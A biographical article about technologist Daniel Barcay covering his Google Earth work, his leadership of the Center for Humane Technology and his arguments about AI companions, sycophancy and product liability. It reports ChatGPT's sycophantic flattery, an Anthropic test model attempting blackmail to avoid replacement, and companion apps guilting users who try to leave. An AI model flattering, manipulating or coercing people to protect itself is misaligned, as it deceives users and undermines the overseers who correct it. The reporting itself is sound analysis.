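# Daniel Barcay, technologist and former executive director of the Center for Humane Technology

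## Education and career in the technology industry before 2024

Daniel Barcay is an American technologist who was executive director of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) from early 2024 to early 2026. He had spent most of the previous two decades in the technology industry. He was a software engineer at Google, chief technology officer of Thiel Macro (a firm that invests the entrepreneur Peter Thiel's money), and a vice president at the satellite company Planet Labs. Shortly before joining CHT, he was a research fellow at Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of computing.

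CHT is a US nonprofit that campaigns to change the incentives behind social media and AI. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in 2018. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google. Raskin is a designer who, according to the Utopias podcast episode *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new material so that a reader never reaches the bottom of a page. Much of CHT's early work concerned the attention economy, in which companies earn money by holding people's attention, usually to sell advertising. These companies profit when users stay longer, whether or not they are glad they stayed, so designers have a reason to build products that are hard to put down. CHT worked with the makers of *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary that brought this argument to 100 million people in 189 countries, according to *AI’s shift to the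 intimacy economy* (2025), a newsletter from Project Liberty, an allied group.

Patents, a company blog post and a press profile document part of Barcay's time at Google. The only sources for nearly everything else about his early career are short biographies, most of them undated and some clearly copied from one another.

### Education

Barcay earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2006 from Pomona College, a liberal arts college in California, according to *Daniel Barcay*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org. The profile also lists an internship early in his career at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory in New Mexico best known for nuclear weapons research. He worked there on multi-layered thin-film deposition, a process of laying very thin coats of material on a surface one after another, which is used to make computer chips and lens coatings.

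The Org is the only source for Barcay's 2006 degree and his internship, and it gives no date for the internship. The Center for Humane Technology's staff biography, *Daniel Barcay*, begins with Google and mentions neither. A 2006 degree is consistent with what is known of his start at Google.

### Google

Barcay's first job after college was at Google, which he seems to have joined in about 2006. According to *Google Earth software engineer tracks flights tours and trees*, a profile in the travel trade publication PhocusWire, he had worked at the company's Mountain View headquarters for "more than five years". The profile is undated but mentions a flight he made in 2011, so it was written that year or later. The Org lists his title as senior software engineer.

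Most of his traceable work was on Google Earth, an interactive globe that lays satellite photographs over a three-dimensional model of the terrain. Patent Leaderboard's *Daniel Barcay* lists him as an inventor on eight US patents, all from Google. Two titles appear twice with the same co-inventors, so the patents seem to cover six inventions.

| Invention | Co-inventors | US patents granted |
|---|---|---|
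| Touring in a geographic information system | Michael Weiss-Malik | October 2012, January 2016 |
| Panning using virtual surfaces | Gokul Varadhan | January 2014 |
| Rendering and navigating photographic panoramas with depth information | Greg Coombe, Gokul Varadhan, Francois Bailly | March 2014, May 2015 |
| Guided navigation through geo-located panoramas | Gokul Varadhan | September 2014 |
| Real-time view synchronization across multiple networked devices | Jason Holt | September 2014 |
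| Generating cinematic flyby sequences following paths and GPS tracks | none | November 2016 |

The grant dates don't reliably show when he did the work, because patent offices take years to decide. The panning invention, for instance, goes back to a US application of 14 April 2008, but its European patent came out in 2014.

*Panning Using Virtual Surfaces* (Varadhan and Barcay, 2014), that patent, gives a fair idea of what the job involved. It first describes the usual way of dragging a globe with a mouse. When the user clicks on a spot, the program extends a line from the viewer's position through the cursor and finds where it hits the terrain. It then creates an invisible sphere, centred on the middle of the Earth, that passes through that point. As the mouse moves, the program extends a new line, finds where it meets the sphere, and turns the globe by the angle between the old point and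 the new one, so the place the user grabbed stays under the cursor.

This works well for someone looking straight down. Near the horizon, the line only grazes the sphere, so a tiny mouse movement shifts the meeting point a long way and the globe lurches. Varadhan and Barcay fixed this with a second invisible surface, which joins the sphere smoothly before the horizon and curves the other way. The program uses this surface instead of the sphere close to the horizon. In one version, the globe turns by the same number of degrees for every pixel of mouse movement anywhere on the second surface. That rate matches the rate at the point where the two surfaces join, so the user feels no jolt when crossing between them. Moving the mouse back can also return the globe to where it started, and dragging into the sky can stop the motion.

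Barcay is one of two inventors named on a patent for guided tours in geographic software. *Touring in a Geographic Information System* (European Patent Office, 2013) dates the first application to 12 August 2008 and describes a tour as a set of actions, each with its own time and at least one chosen by the user, which the program carries out to take the viewer on a guided flight. The text of the US patent, reproduced in PatSnap's *Touring in a geographic information system*, names Google Earth as an example of a system that could offer such tours, and Google Earth added a tour feature in version 5.0. PhocusWire traces the feature to Barcay's paragliding. He planned his flights in Google Earth and loaded the GPS tracks into it afterwards. This account probably came from Barcay himself, since the profile is based on an interview with him, but the patent supports his role in inventing the feature.

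Barcay worked on Liquid Galaxy, a ring of screens that surrounds the viewer with a continuous picture from Google Earth. Jason Holt, the software engineer who shares the view-synchronisation patent with him, described its development in Google's *Sometimes eight screens are better than one* (2009). Holt and some fellow engineers began in June 2008 with spare computers and three screens, on which they played sequences of still Street View photographs in step. They did this in their "20% time", the part of the working week that Google let engineers spend on their own projects. In July 2009 Barcay, an engineer on the Google Earth team, modified the Google Earth program so that several computers would keep their views synchronised. Viewers could then fly anywhere on the globe, or to the Moon or Mars, and look around on the way.

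Holt's team took an installation to the COP15 climate conference in Copenhagen that December. Google (2011) later reported that it had built dozens of Liquid Galaxies around the world, released the code for anyone to use, and put Google Earth on 48 screens for an architecture centre in Paris.

Barcay's part in two other Google projects is much less well documented. CHT credits him with helping to build Latitude and with machine-learning research. Latitude, a feature of Google's mobile maps, let people share their location with friends they chose (Google, 2009). It could also keep a history of where a user had been, and Google later opened it to outside developers through an interface that it promoted as a way to build location into their own apps. Latitude was an early consumer product that depended on people continuously handing over data about themselves, so Barcay's work on it would be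 interesting in light of his later criticism of the industry. But CHT does not describe what he did on it, and none of his patents has a title related to location sharing. CHT gives no subject, date or publication for the machine-learning research.

The biographies also differ in how much credit they give him for Google Earth. The Center for Humane Technology and Project Liberty both say he helped build it, while his contributor page at Tech Policy Press credits him with "launching Google Earth".

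The dates make "helped build" a more accurate description of Barcay's work on Google Earth than "launching". Google Earth began as the work of Keyhole, a mapping company that John Hanke co-founded in 2001 and Google bought in October 2004. Google turned Keyhole's technology into Google Earth in July 2005, according to O'Reilly's speaker biography *John Hanke*. NASA's *An Accidental Activist* gives a similar date. It says that Rebecca Moore, an engineering manager at Google, used the program in the summer of 2005, two months after its release, to examine a logging plan near her home. If The Org's date for his degree is right, Barcay was still a student when Google Earth launched. PhocusWire's "more than five years" is too imprecise to establish the month he started, but the earliest dated trace of his work on this kind of software is the panning application of April 2008, nearly three years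 after the launch. "Launching" could refer to a later version, perhaps the one that introduced tours, but a reader who did not know the history would not take it that way.

### Thiel Macro

After Google, Barcay moved into finance at Thiel Macro, a private investment firm. Blockworks' *David Kalk*, a biography of one of the firm's former chief investment officers, calls it Peter Thiel's family office, a company that manages one wealthy person's or family's money. Zonebourse's *Pat Kenary*, a profile of another former chief investment officer, calls it a hedge fund manager but adds that the capital was Thiel's own, so the two descriptions are compatible. Macro traders bet on movements of whole economies, such as changes in interest rates or currencies, more than on the fortunes of single companies.

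Barcay was the firm's chief technology officer and, according to The Org, also a vice president at some point. CHT describes his work there as building predictive models of "global-scale market phenomena". No source gives dates for the job, which came between Google and Planet, or explains what the models predicted, what data they used or whether they made money. The firm had no outside clients, so it had little reason to publish these details.

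Project Liberty summarises this part of his career as product and technology posts at "various high-growth tech companies". That description fits Planet well enough, but not the investment firm where he was chief technology officer.

### Planet Labs

Planet Labs, now usually called Planet, operates satellites that photograph the Earth. It set out to photograph all of the Earth's landmass every day, according to Planet's *Using Space to Help Life on Earth*, and to sell the images to customers beyond the farming and defence businesses that had traditionally bought such pictures.

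By 2018 the company could do this, but it had more photographs than anyone could look through. In slides for a European Space Agency event that year, Planet reported taking 1.5 million images and receiving more than six terabytes of data a day. On average it held over 800 pictures of any given place on land. A customer who wants to know where a forest has shrunk, or how fast a city is spreading, needs software to find the answer in the pictures. Planet called its goal a "Queryable Earth" and compared it to what Google had done for the internet. Machine learning would identify what was in the images, and customers could then search them.

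Barcay's job was part of this second stage. CHT writes that, as a vice president of product, he led teams building a platform that let users extract useful information from a "deep stack" of daily satellite images, meaning pictures of the same place taken on successive days. DLD's speaker page *Daniel Barcay*, from a January 2025 technology conference in Munich, has almost the same sentence, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. Neither page identifies a product that his teams released.

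Barcay's titles and dates at Planet are uncertain. The Org lists him as vice president of platform product and as vice president of strategy, without dates. In 2021, as Planet prepared to go public, it announced that Nate Gonzalez was joining as "the new VP of Platform Product". If Gonzalez replaced Barcay, then Barcay was at Planet by 2021 and moved to strategy at about that time. This is a guess from matching titles, and companies reuse titles and can give similar ones to two people at once.

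### Leadership teaching and the Antikythera fellowship

During or between these jobs, Barcay studied leadership development, team dynamics and adult-developmental psychology, the study of how people's thinking continues to change in adulthood. In what CHT calls his leadership development practice, he also trains other leaders in ways of thinking meant to help them cope with complexity and uncertainty. CHT does not say where he studied, when the practice began or who his clients have been.

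Barcay's last known post before CHT was at Antikythera, a think tank founded in 2022 and based at the Berggruen Institute, a nonprofit in Los Angeles. Directed by the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton, Antikythera studies what it calls planetary computation, roughly the world's computers, networks and sensors considered as a single system. Barcay's earlier engineering work on a digital globe, and then on daily images of the Earth, was relevant to this subject.

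Barcay almost certainly took part in Antikythera's first studio, which ran from February to June 2023 in Los Angeles, Mexico City and Beijing. The Org lists him as a "Studio Research Fellow", and the next studio, in London, began in June 2024, when he was already running CHT. For the first studio, the organisers planned for 15 to 18 researchers from different countries and disciplines, and offered them housing and $4,000 a month, according to e-flux's *Call for researchers* (2022).

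His work there is less certain. The project list in Antikythera's *2024 Research Studio, CSM, London* identifies contributors to the 2023 studio by occupation, and a "Planet Labs, Strategy Advisor" appears on two projects. One studied how rival powers might build simulations of the whole planet and sabotage each other's. The other, HAIID, studied how people's dealings with computers would change once AI could process "complex psychosocial phenomena". The job description fits Barcay, who had held a strategy post at Planet, but the list doesn't name the adviser. If it was Barcay, he was working on the psychological side of AI in the first half of 2023, some months before he moved to CHT.

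## Posts at the Center for Humane Technology and work since 2026

Barcay became CHT's executive director in about March 2024, apparently from outside the organization. In February 2026 CHT announced that its chief operating officer, Julie Guirado, would take over and that Barcay would become a senior fellow. By June he was writing about AI on a residency in Paris.

### The route to CHT

No written source gives Barcay's reasons for joining CHT. He talked about his history in *From Social Media to AI* (2025), a Harvest Series podcast interview by the journalist Rose Claverie, recorded in Kaplankaya, Turkey. Its chapters include "Daniel's personal journey", which starts at 37 minutes, and "Courage: leaving Google", which starts at 40. The episode's written summary covers only his views on social media and AI.

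The second chapter title could refer to Barcay's departure from Google or to that of CHT's co-founder Tristan Harris. Barcay worked at Thiel Macro and Planet between leaving Google and joining CHT. His interview with Project Liberty the following month covers CHT's view of AI but not how he came to work at CHT.

There is no sign that he held an earlier post at CHT. His CHT biography describes him as "recently" a research fellow at Antikythera and mentions no other role at CHT, and The Org lists none either. CHT's tax returns up to June 2023 don't name him, but they list only officers, board members and the better-paid staff, so he could have advised CHT informally or done a small amount of paid work without appearing in them.

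### Who ran CHT before him

Most US tax-exempt organisations must file Form 990, a yearly return that lists their officers. ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* collects CHT's returns from its first years onward. The table gives the executive director named in each return, with CHT's revenue and spending in millions of dollars.

| Year to June | Executive director | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
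| 2018 | Tristan Harris | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | Tristan Harris | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | Randima Fernando | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | Randima Fernando | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2022 | Randima Fernando | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | Tristan Harris | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | Randima Fernando | 3.6 | 6.3 |

Harris and Fernando, two of CHT's three co-founders, had therefore alternated as executive director for six years. The return for the year to June 2023, when Harris was executive director, lists Fernando as training lead. The returns don't show when in a given year each handover took place. According to the returns, Barcay was the first executive director who was not a co-founder.

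His start date is less clear from the returns. The Org gives March 2024 and Project Liberty gives "early 2024", so he should have been in charge for about the last four months of the fiscal year ending in June 2024. But the return for that year lists Fernando as executive director and doesn't mention Barcay.

The way these forms report pay may partly explain Barcay's absence from the list. An organisation whose accounting year ends in June reports each person's pay for the calendar year that ended during it. Here that was 2023, when Barcay had presumably earned nothing from CHT. But the list includes five unpaid board members, so people could be listed without pay. CHT also didn't always list only one person per post, as the previous year's return has two chief operating officers. CHT may simply have left Barcay out, or he may have begun work in the spring and formally become an officer later.

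Barcay was executive director by 26 September 2024. An episode description with that date, in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Your Undivided Attention*, calls him "CHT Executive Director Daniel Barcay". March 2024 is still the best date for his arrival at CHT. It fits Project Liberty's account, which draws on an interview with him, and he was almost certainly appearing on CHT's podcast by May.

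### Running the organisation

Barcay took over when CHT was spending far more than it was raising. According to ProPublica, it received about $3.6 million in the year to June 2024, 92% of it in donations, and spent $6.3 million, nearly double the previous year's spending. Salaries account for less than a quarter of the increase, and the summary figures don't show what the rest paid for.

CHT could afford this for a while because it had raised $9.5 million the year before. Its net assets fell from $8.8 million to $6.0 million, enough to cover slightly less than one more year at the same rate of spending. Most of the year had passed before Barcay arrived, so the deficit is weak evidence of how he managed money, but it probably made fundraising a pressing part of his job. In January 2025 CHT used the notes to one of his podcast episodes to advertise for a new director of philanthropy.

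Barcay shared the leadership with Tristan Harris, a much better-known co-founder. The center's job advert *Principal Liaison for Tristan Harris*, online in October 2025, describes Harris as a "public intellectual" whose work included research, writing, speaking, fundraising and maintaining important relationships. The liaison would support Harris directly and coordinate between him and the rest of CHT, "especially the Executive Director and the Chief Operating Officer". This suggests that Barcay and Guirado ran the organisation while Harris worked somewhat apart from it.

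It is harder to tell how Barcay and Guirado divided the work. Center for Humane Technology's *Julie Guirado* credits her, as chief operating officer, with planning and carrying out strategy across operations, communications and the organisation's growth. She also helped to connect CHT's publicity to its policy work and its support for lawsuits. This broad role would have left Barcay more time for public speaking than the head of a small nonprofit usually has. She probably became chief operating officer during his tenure, since the return for the year to June 2024 names Maria Bridge in that post.

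CHT's own biography of Barcay lists nothing that he did as executive director.

CHT's work in this period is better documented than Barcay's role in it. Project Liberty reported that by October 2025 CHT had supported three prominent lawsuits, including those over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had used AI chatbots. CHT also backed the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would apply product liability to AI systems, making those who build and sell them legally responsible for harm caused by defects. Barcay spoke for CHT on both the lawsuits and the bill. It is not known whether he chose the cases or negotiated CHT's part in them.

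He later joined the board. Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board*, in a copy from January 2026, lists him as one of seven members. Harris was the only other member from CHT. Four others had each founded or co-founded an organisation: the petition site Change.org, the microlending nonprofit Kiva, and the software companies NationBuilder and Anaconda. The seventh, Gayle Karen Young, was a partner at the firm Cultivating Leadership. Barcay probably joined after June 2024, because the return for the year to that month does not list him as a board member. It is unclear whether he kept the seat when he stopped being executive director.

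### Co-hosting the podcast

By June 2024, Barcay had joined Harris and Aza Raskin as a co-host of *Your Undivided Attention*, CHT's fortnightly podcast, according to a copy of its Apple Podcasts page from that month.

His first known episode is "War is a Laboratory for AI", which CHT released on 23 May 2024. The guest was Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped the Department of Defense write much of its policy on AI in weapons. The description in My Podcast Data lists the interviewers only as "Tristan and Daniel". This Daniel was almost certainly Barcay, who was a listed co-host within weeks. Harris's friend Daniel Schmachtenberger had also been on the podcast several times, but as a guest. Barcay may have appeared on an earlier episode that spring.

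Within a few months he was leading interviews without Harris or Raskin. In September 2024 he spoke to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, AI researcher and prominent critic of the AI industry, about Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*. In January 2025 he interviewed Srdja Popovic, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic as a young activist and now advises peaceful protest movements.

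Co-hosting was an addition to the executive director's job, and Guirado has not taken over as a host. A copy of the Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention* page from 24 November 2026 names only Harris and Raskin, the two hosts before Barcay joined.

He also represented CHT at conferences, speaking at DLD, a technology conference in Munich, in January 2025 and attending the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, a year later. He and Harris described the Davos meeting in a podcast episode that included a panel discussion from the event. The panellists were Harris and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention* listing from June 2026. It is unclear from the episode whether Barcay also spoke on stage at Davos.

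### The handover in 2026

CHT announced the change on 2 February 2026, within weeks of the Davos meeting. The known record of the announcement is an aggregator's summary of a post by Harris.

The Center for Humane Technology's biography of Guirado confirms her new title and lists chief operating officer as her previous post. She was born in France and studied at the business school ESSEC, then studied organisational psychology at Harvard. Before joining CHT, she ran finance and operations teams at businesses and nonprofits. Her background is in management, while Barcay's was in engineering and product development. Her biography doesn't mention Barcay or give a reason for the change, so it doesn't show whether this difference reflects CHT's priorities.

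Barcay's staff page on the CHT website still listed him as executive director in a copy from April 2026, two months after the announcement. Biographies that rely on the page may repeat the outdated title.

The Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention* podcast page listed Harris, Raskin and Barcay as co-hosts in December 2025, but only Harris and Raskin in June 2026. The Davos episode, number 127, is the last one known to feature Barcay. His name doesn't appear in the descriptions of the next four episodes, or in those of the six most recent episodes on the November copy of the page.

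### Paris and his present position

From 26 May to 28 June 2026, Barcay was a resident at Résidence Tallard in Paris, where he developed a series of essays and conversations about AI's effects on human relationships, trust in institutions and people's ability to make sense of the world together. The residency's page describes him as a "technologist, researcher, and writer". CHT's earlier description of him as a technologist and "a builder at heart" did not mention writing.

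Much of the programme was public. He spoke about relationships with AI on a panel at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. He also took part in *What Remains*, an evening on AI and human feeling that the art foundation KADIST held at the Cité internationale des arts, a centre for visiting artists. He recorded a video for KADIST about the work of the artist Juan Obando, and gave interviews to *Philosophie Magazine*, to *Usbek & Rica*, a French magazine about the future, and to several podcasters. Artists and philosophers were a new audience for him, as he had mostly addressed the technology world, although his time at Antikythera had already brought him close to academic philosophy.

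This page doesn't mention the senior fellowship. It describes him as "Formerly Executive Director of the Center for Humane Technology" and lists no current role there. Short biographies often leave out lesser titles, so the omission doesn't prove that he had given up the fellowship or never started it. But CHT works on the subjects he went to Paris to write about, so a current post there would have been an obvious thing to include.

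CHT announced the fellowship, but as of December 2026 no later document shows Barcay holding it. It is also unclear what the post was meant to involve. A senior fellow at a US nonprofit usually writes, researches or speaks without managing staff, and the post can be anything from a full-time job to an unpaid affiliation. The last dated record of Barcay's work is from the Paris residency, and he has no known new employer.

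## The public case about AI and human relationships

Barcay's main argument is that AI companies compete for their users' trust and affection, much as social media companies competed for their attention. He thinks this gives them more power to manipulate people, and he wants the law to make them pay for harm while their business models can still change. He made this case in a CHT post in May 2025 and an essay that August, then in interviews and talks. Research on companion apps supports his worry about how some of these products treat their users, but his claim about how many people use AI for companionship is much weaker.

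### The panel with Turkle and McLeod

On 25 April 2025, Barcay hosted a panel at the psychotherapist Esther Perel's conference for therapists. His guests were Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who studies people's relationships with computers, and Justin McLeod, the founder and chief executive of the dating app Hinge. The Center for Humane Technology released an edited recording on 30 May as *People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI* (2025).

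In a post introducing the episode, Barcay stressed Turkle's point that a chatbot has no inner life, even if it seems to have one. He praised three design rules she had proposed for AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants), but didn't list them. Turkle's position is stricter than his. She argues in her 2026 book, which Cooperman (2026) discusses in *Artificial Intimacy*, that any program that says "I" deceives its user. Barcay asked instead how AI products could help people connect with each other, and gave the dating app Hinge as an example. Hinge uses AI to coach people on their profiles and, increasingly, to suggest matches, with the aim of getting them off the app and on to good dates.

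The post also contains his most doubtful factual claim, that personal companionship had become "the top use case for generative AI" that year. Barcay names no source. The most likely one is a ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, published in *Harvard Business Review* in April 2025, which put therapy and companionship first. According to Episcope's *AI and intimacy*, a newsletter essay, therapy, companionship and the search for meaning made up 31% of generative AI use in the ranking, up from 17% a year earlier. But Zao-Sanders worked largely from posts on public forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to write about getting an AI's help with a divorce than with a spreadsheet. Barcay also left out therapy, which CHT's description of the episode includes.

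Two studies of real conversations found far lower figures. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, used automated classifiers on roughly 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. About 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations. People wanted emotional support, personal advice or company in 2.9% of them, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

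Neither study covers dedicated companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI, and the companies behind the studies would prefer low numbers. The share of messages can also differ from the share of people who send them. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, so even 2% of its traffic amounts to many intimate conversations. Still, the "top use case" claim is almost certainly wrong for generative AI in general. Barcay didn't need the claim, because his argument depends on what companies have reason to build.

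### "AI Is Capturing Interiority"

Barcay (2025) makes that argument most fully in *AI Is Capturing Interiority*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion. The essay begins in 1943, when Winston Churchill was overseeing plans to rebuild the House of Commons after German bombs had destroyed it. Many architects wanted a modern chamber, but Churchill wanted to keep the cramped rows of facing benches because he thought British parliamentary habits had grown up around them. "We shape our buildings and afterwards our buildings shape us," he said. Barcay takes from this that tools change people's habits and what they want, rather than simply helping them carry out plans they already have.

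The story shows why early design choices matter, but Churchill was defending a layout that had been used for centuries, and nobody has comparable experience with chatbots. The example supports Barcay's call for care much better than it supports any particular design.

"Interiority" means a person's inner life, including the thoughts, feelings and wishes that other people can't see. The essay uses the word only in its title, but describes in some detail how a company might capture a person's inner life. Barcay writes that social media firms competed for attention, which led to compulsive use and political division. Unlike earlier software, chatbots can respond to a user's tone and word choice, and infer moods, personality quirks and tensions with other people. He calls this making the social world "computable". Products can then compete for affection, intimacy, trust and loyalty.

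To win that competition, a company needs to know its users well, which leads to what Barcay calls the race for context. The chatbot that has the most information about someone's worries, ambitions and relationships will seem to understand them best, so they will keep using it and tell it more. His example is ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on a user's past conversations. He says it gives people no meaningful choice about what the system uses. This is an overstatement, since OpenAI let users turn the feature off or open a temporary chat that bypassed it. They had much less control over which details ChatGPT took from old conversations, and that may be what he meant.

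Barcay thinks companies and governments could deliberately use what an AI system knows about a user against that user. He notes that Google, Microsoft and Perplexity were building advertising into their AI products, and argues that a system that knows a person's fears can persuade them in ways that a link beside search results can't. An authoritarian government could use the same ability to stir up its supporters and calm or confuse its critics, which would be harder to notice than a blocked website.

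Chatbots can also become sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people like, and people often like flattery, so sycophancy is a likely result. Barcay cites OpenAI's update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT praise banal questions as profound and encourage delusions. He calls it "the logical outcome of training on human desires". OpenAI's own explanation largely supports this view. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened a signal that had limited sycophancy.

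He compares users to a king whose courtiers hide bad news from him. The king may be sensible and well-meaning, but he decides badly because nobody tells him the truth. Barcay fears that AI could give billions of people flattering courtiers of their own. This is the best passage in the essay because it explains why flattery would harm even someone who is neither vain nor lonely.

The next step in Barcay's argument is weaker. He calls sycophancy a mild form of deception, then cites studies in which models deceived people strategically, including one in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The engineer was fictional, and Anthropic had built the scenario to see what the model would do under pressure. The result is worrying, but the model was trying to protect itself, so the study provides little evidence about whether chatbots that learn to please users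 go on to deceive them in more serious ways.

### What research has found about AI companions

The best support for Barcay's view of incentives is research on how companion apps behave when people try to leave. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a May 2026 paper by Julian De Freitas, a business school professor who studies these apps. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all used emotionally manipulative tactics when users signalled they were about to go. Some made the user feel guilty, and some implied that the user wasn't free to end the conversation.

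De Freitas also argues that people's bonds with these systems have the four marks by which psychologists recognise attachment. People want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with their lives. Some of the evidence is thin, including one study of 14 Replika users. In another study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to any human except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. This result suggests that Barcay's argument fits companion apps better than general-purpose assistants, though his essay treats the two as much the same.

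De Freitas does not consider attachment harmful in itself. Reliable support can help people, and he attributes the harm to companions that respond inconsistently, for instance after an abrupt update. Other results are also mixed. Episcope reports that in October 2025, researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found sycophantic chatbots made people surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends. The same essay cites a March 2026 study in which practising with a language model seemed to improve people's empathy in conversations with other humans.

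One objection to Barcay is that people were lonely before AI. A reader replied to his May post that AI had become a scapegoat for people's poor relational skills. A therapist commenting on a later CHT article made the point more carefully, calling AI companions a "symptom and accelerant" of a breakdown in human ties that policy and economic life had already caused. The objection has some merit. Participants in a discussion described in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* pointed to screen-based work and to Americans eating alone more often. Episcope adds that practitioners who work with troubled teenagers find that some of the teenagers confide in AI because they have nobody else.

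Barcay has not answered this objection directly in his known writing. In his essay, he partly anticipates it by blaming social media for damaging relationships, but social media is only one of many causes of loneliness. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a better reply. It counts a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or than they would have been with a more responsibly designed one. A chatbot could leave a lonely teenager better off than having no companion and still be harmful by the second standard if it made the teenager feel guilty for logging off. The paper presents its list of harms as speculative hypotheses for others to test.

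### Autonomous agents and flash crashes

Barcay's September 2025 Harvest Series interview covered relationships as well as the danger that people could lose control of AI agents acting on their own. The conversation moved from whether anyone can prevent "AI chaos" to the lessons of financial flash crashes, and then to autonomous agents. The comparison with markets was a natural one for Barcay, who had built market models at Thiel Macro.

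The best-known flash crash took place on 6 May 2010. A sell order for 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion set off a chain reaction, and the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in roughly ten minutes, according to IT Brew (2025). US regulators later explained that the program handling the order sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. Nearly $1 trillion in value disappeared within minutes, and the market took over half an hour to correct itself, according to *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025).

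In the 2010 crash, each trading program was following its instructions, and the damage came from the programs interacting faster than people could react. AI agents that buy, negotiate and send messages for different owners could set each other off in a similar way, and they could be harder to stop. An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago exchange was enough to stop the fall in the contracts at the centre of the crash, but no single exchange could pause all the agents working across the open internet. On the other hand, most of what agents do is slower than high-speed trading and less tightly linked, so a local failure is less likely to spread.

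### Liability, design and professional codes

Product liability is the most developed of Barcay's remedies, and he discussed it in the Harvest interview and again with Project Liberty in October 2025. The legal question is whether an AI system counts as a product or a service. Someone harmed by a service usually has to show that the provider was careless, while the maker of a product can face stricter rules and may have to pay for a defective design or for failing to warn of a danger.

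Barcay prefers this approach for economic reasons. "The market manages risk when harms appear on balance sheets," he told Project Liberty, adding that for many AI products this was nowhere close to happening. If a company expects to pay for the damage its chatbot does, it has a reason to make the chatbot safer, and legislators don't have to specify how. In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, the legal scholar Gordon-Tapiero likewise proposes product liability, arguing that AI companions make money by fostering dependency. She also lists their benefits and wants rules that preserve them.

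Courts act after someone has been hurt, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide because suicides usually have several causes. A young company may also have too little money to pay for the harm it does.

His other proposals are less detailed. The Harvest interview covered design solutions and codes of responsibility for engineers, though it is unclear whether he wanted a binding licence, like a civil engineer's, or a voluntary pledge. He suggested that individuals use AI "less reflexively" and ask whether it gave them more choice. That advice is reasonable, but it fits poorly with an essay arguing that these systems influence people in ways they can't detect.

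Barcay told Project Liberty that the incentives behind chatbots and agents would stay "malleable" for another 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, that period would end between October 2026 and April 2027.

### The Character.AI case

The most prominent test of the liability argument so far is the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The app lets people talk to invented characters, many modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. CHT supported the lawsuit over his death, and Barcay used youth suicide and Character.AI as a case study in the Harvest interview.

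Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024. She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused her son's death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, its financial backer.

Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words, as it protects those of video game characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that stage and allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product liability law. The ruling was an early success for the approach Barcay favours, but she was deciding only whether the case could continue. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused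 Setzer's death.

By then, the company had already added pop-ups that pointed users to mental health resources and barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its bots, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. Public criticism and a Senate inquiry were also pushing it toward such changes, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

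Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026) reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quoted a court filing in which the company cited high costs and possible liabilities from litigation. A year after Barcay said that such harms were nowhere close to appearing on balance sheets, they had helped to bankrupt a company once valued at $1 billion. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because the app was also expensive to run and competed with ChatGPT and Gemini.

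Character.ai held an auction in December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.ai's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million and says the deal covers 21 million user accounts. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the app running and will not receive the accounts of under-18s.

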